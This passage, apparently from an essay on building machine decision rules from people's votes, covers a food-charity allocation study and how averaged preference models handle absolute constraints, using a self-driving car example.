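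Averaging is also more attractive when the stakes are ordinary, because few people have an absolute constraint about, for example, which food pantry gets a delivery. Some of the same researchers helped a Pittsburgh charity decide which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the fitted models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

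Where people have constraints, publishing the distribution of views would be more honest than publishing an average alone. For the ten people in the example, it would show that nine would swerve to save two people and one would not swerve even to save a thousand. Noothigattu and colleagues suggest summarising voters with several models instead of one, which would keep such groups separate, but they acknowledge that this raises the question of how to combine the groups' verdicts. Better models of individuals, such as those that learn each person's thresholds, would not answer that question either.

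The remaining option is to settle constraints by other means, such as legislation or public deliberation, and use averaged weights only to choose among the actions those constraints permit. If a legislature banned swerving into bystanders, the car would obey the ban regardless of how large the tenth person's weight was or how the researcher scaled it. The ban would overrule nine people out of ten, which is a drawback of any constraint that protects individuals from a majority.
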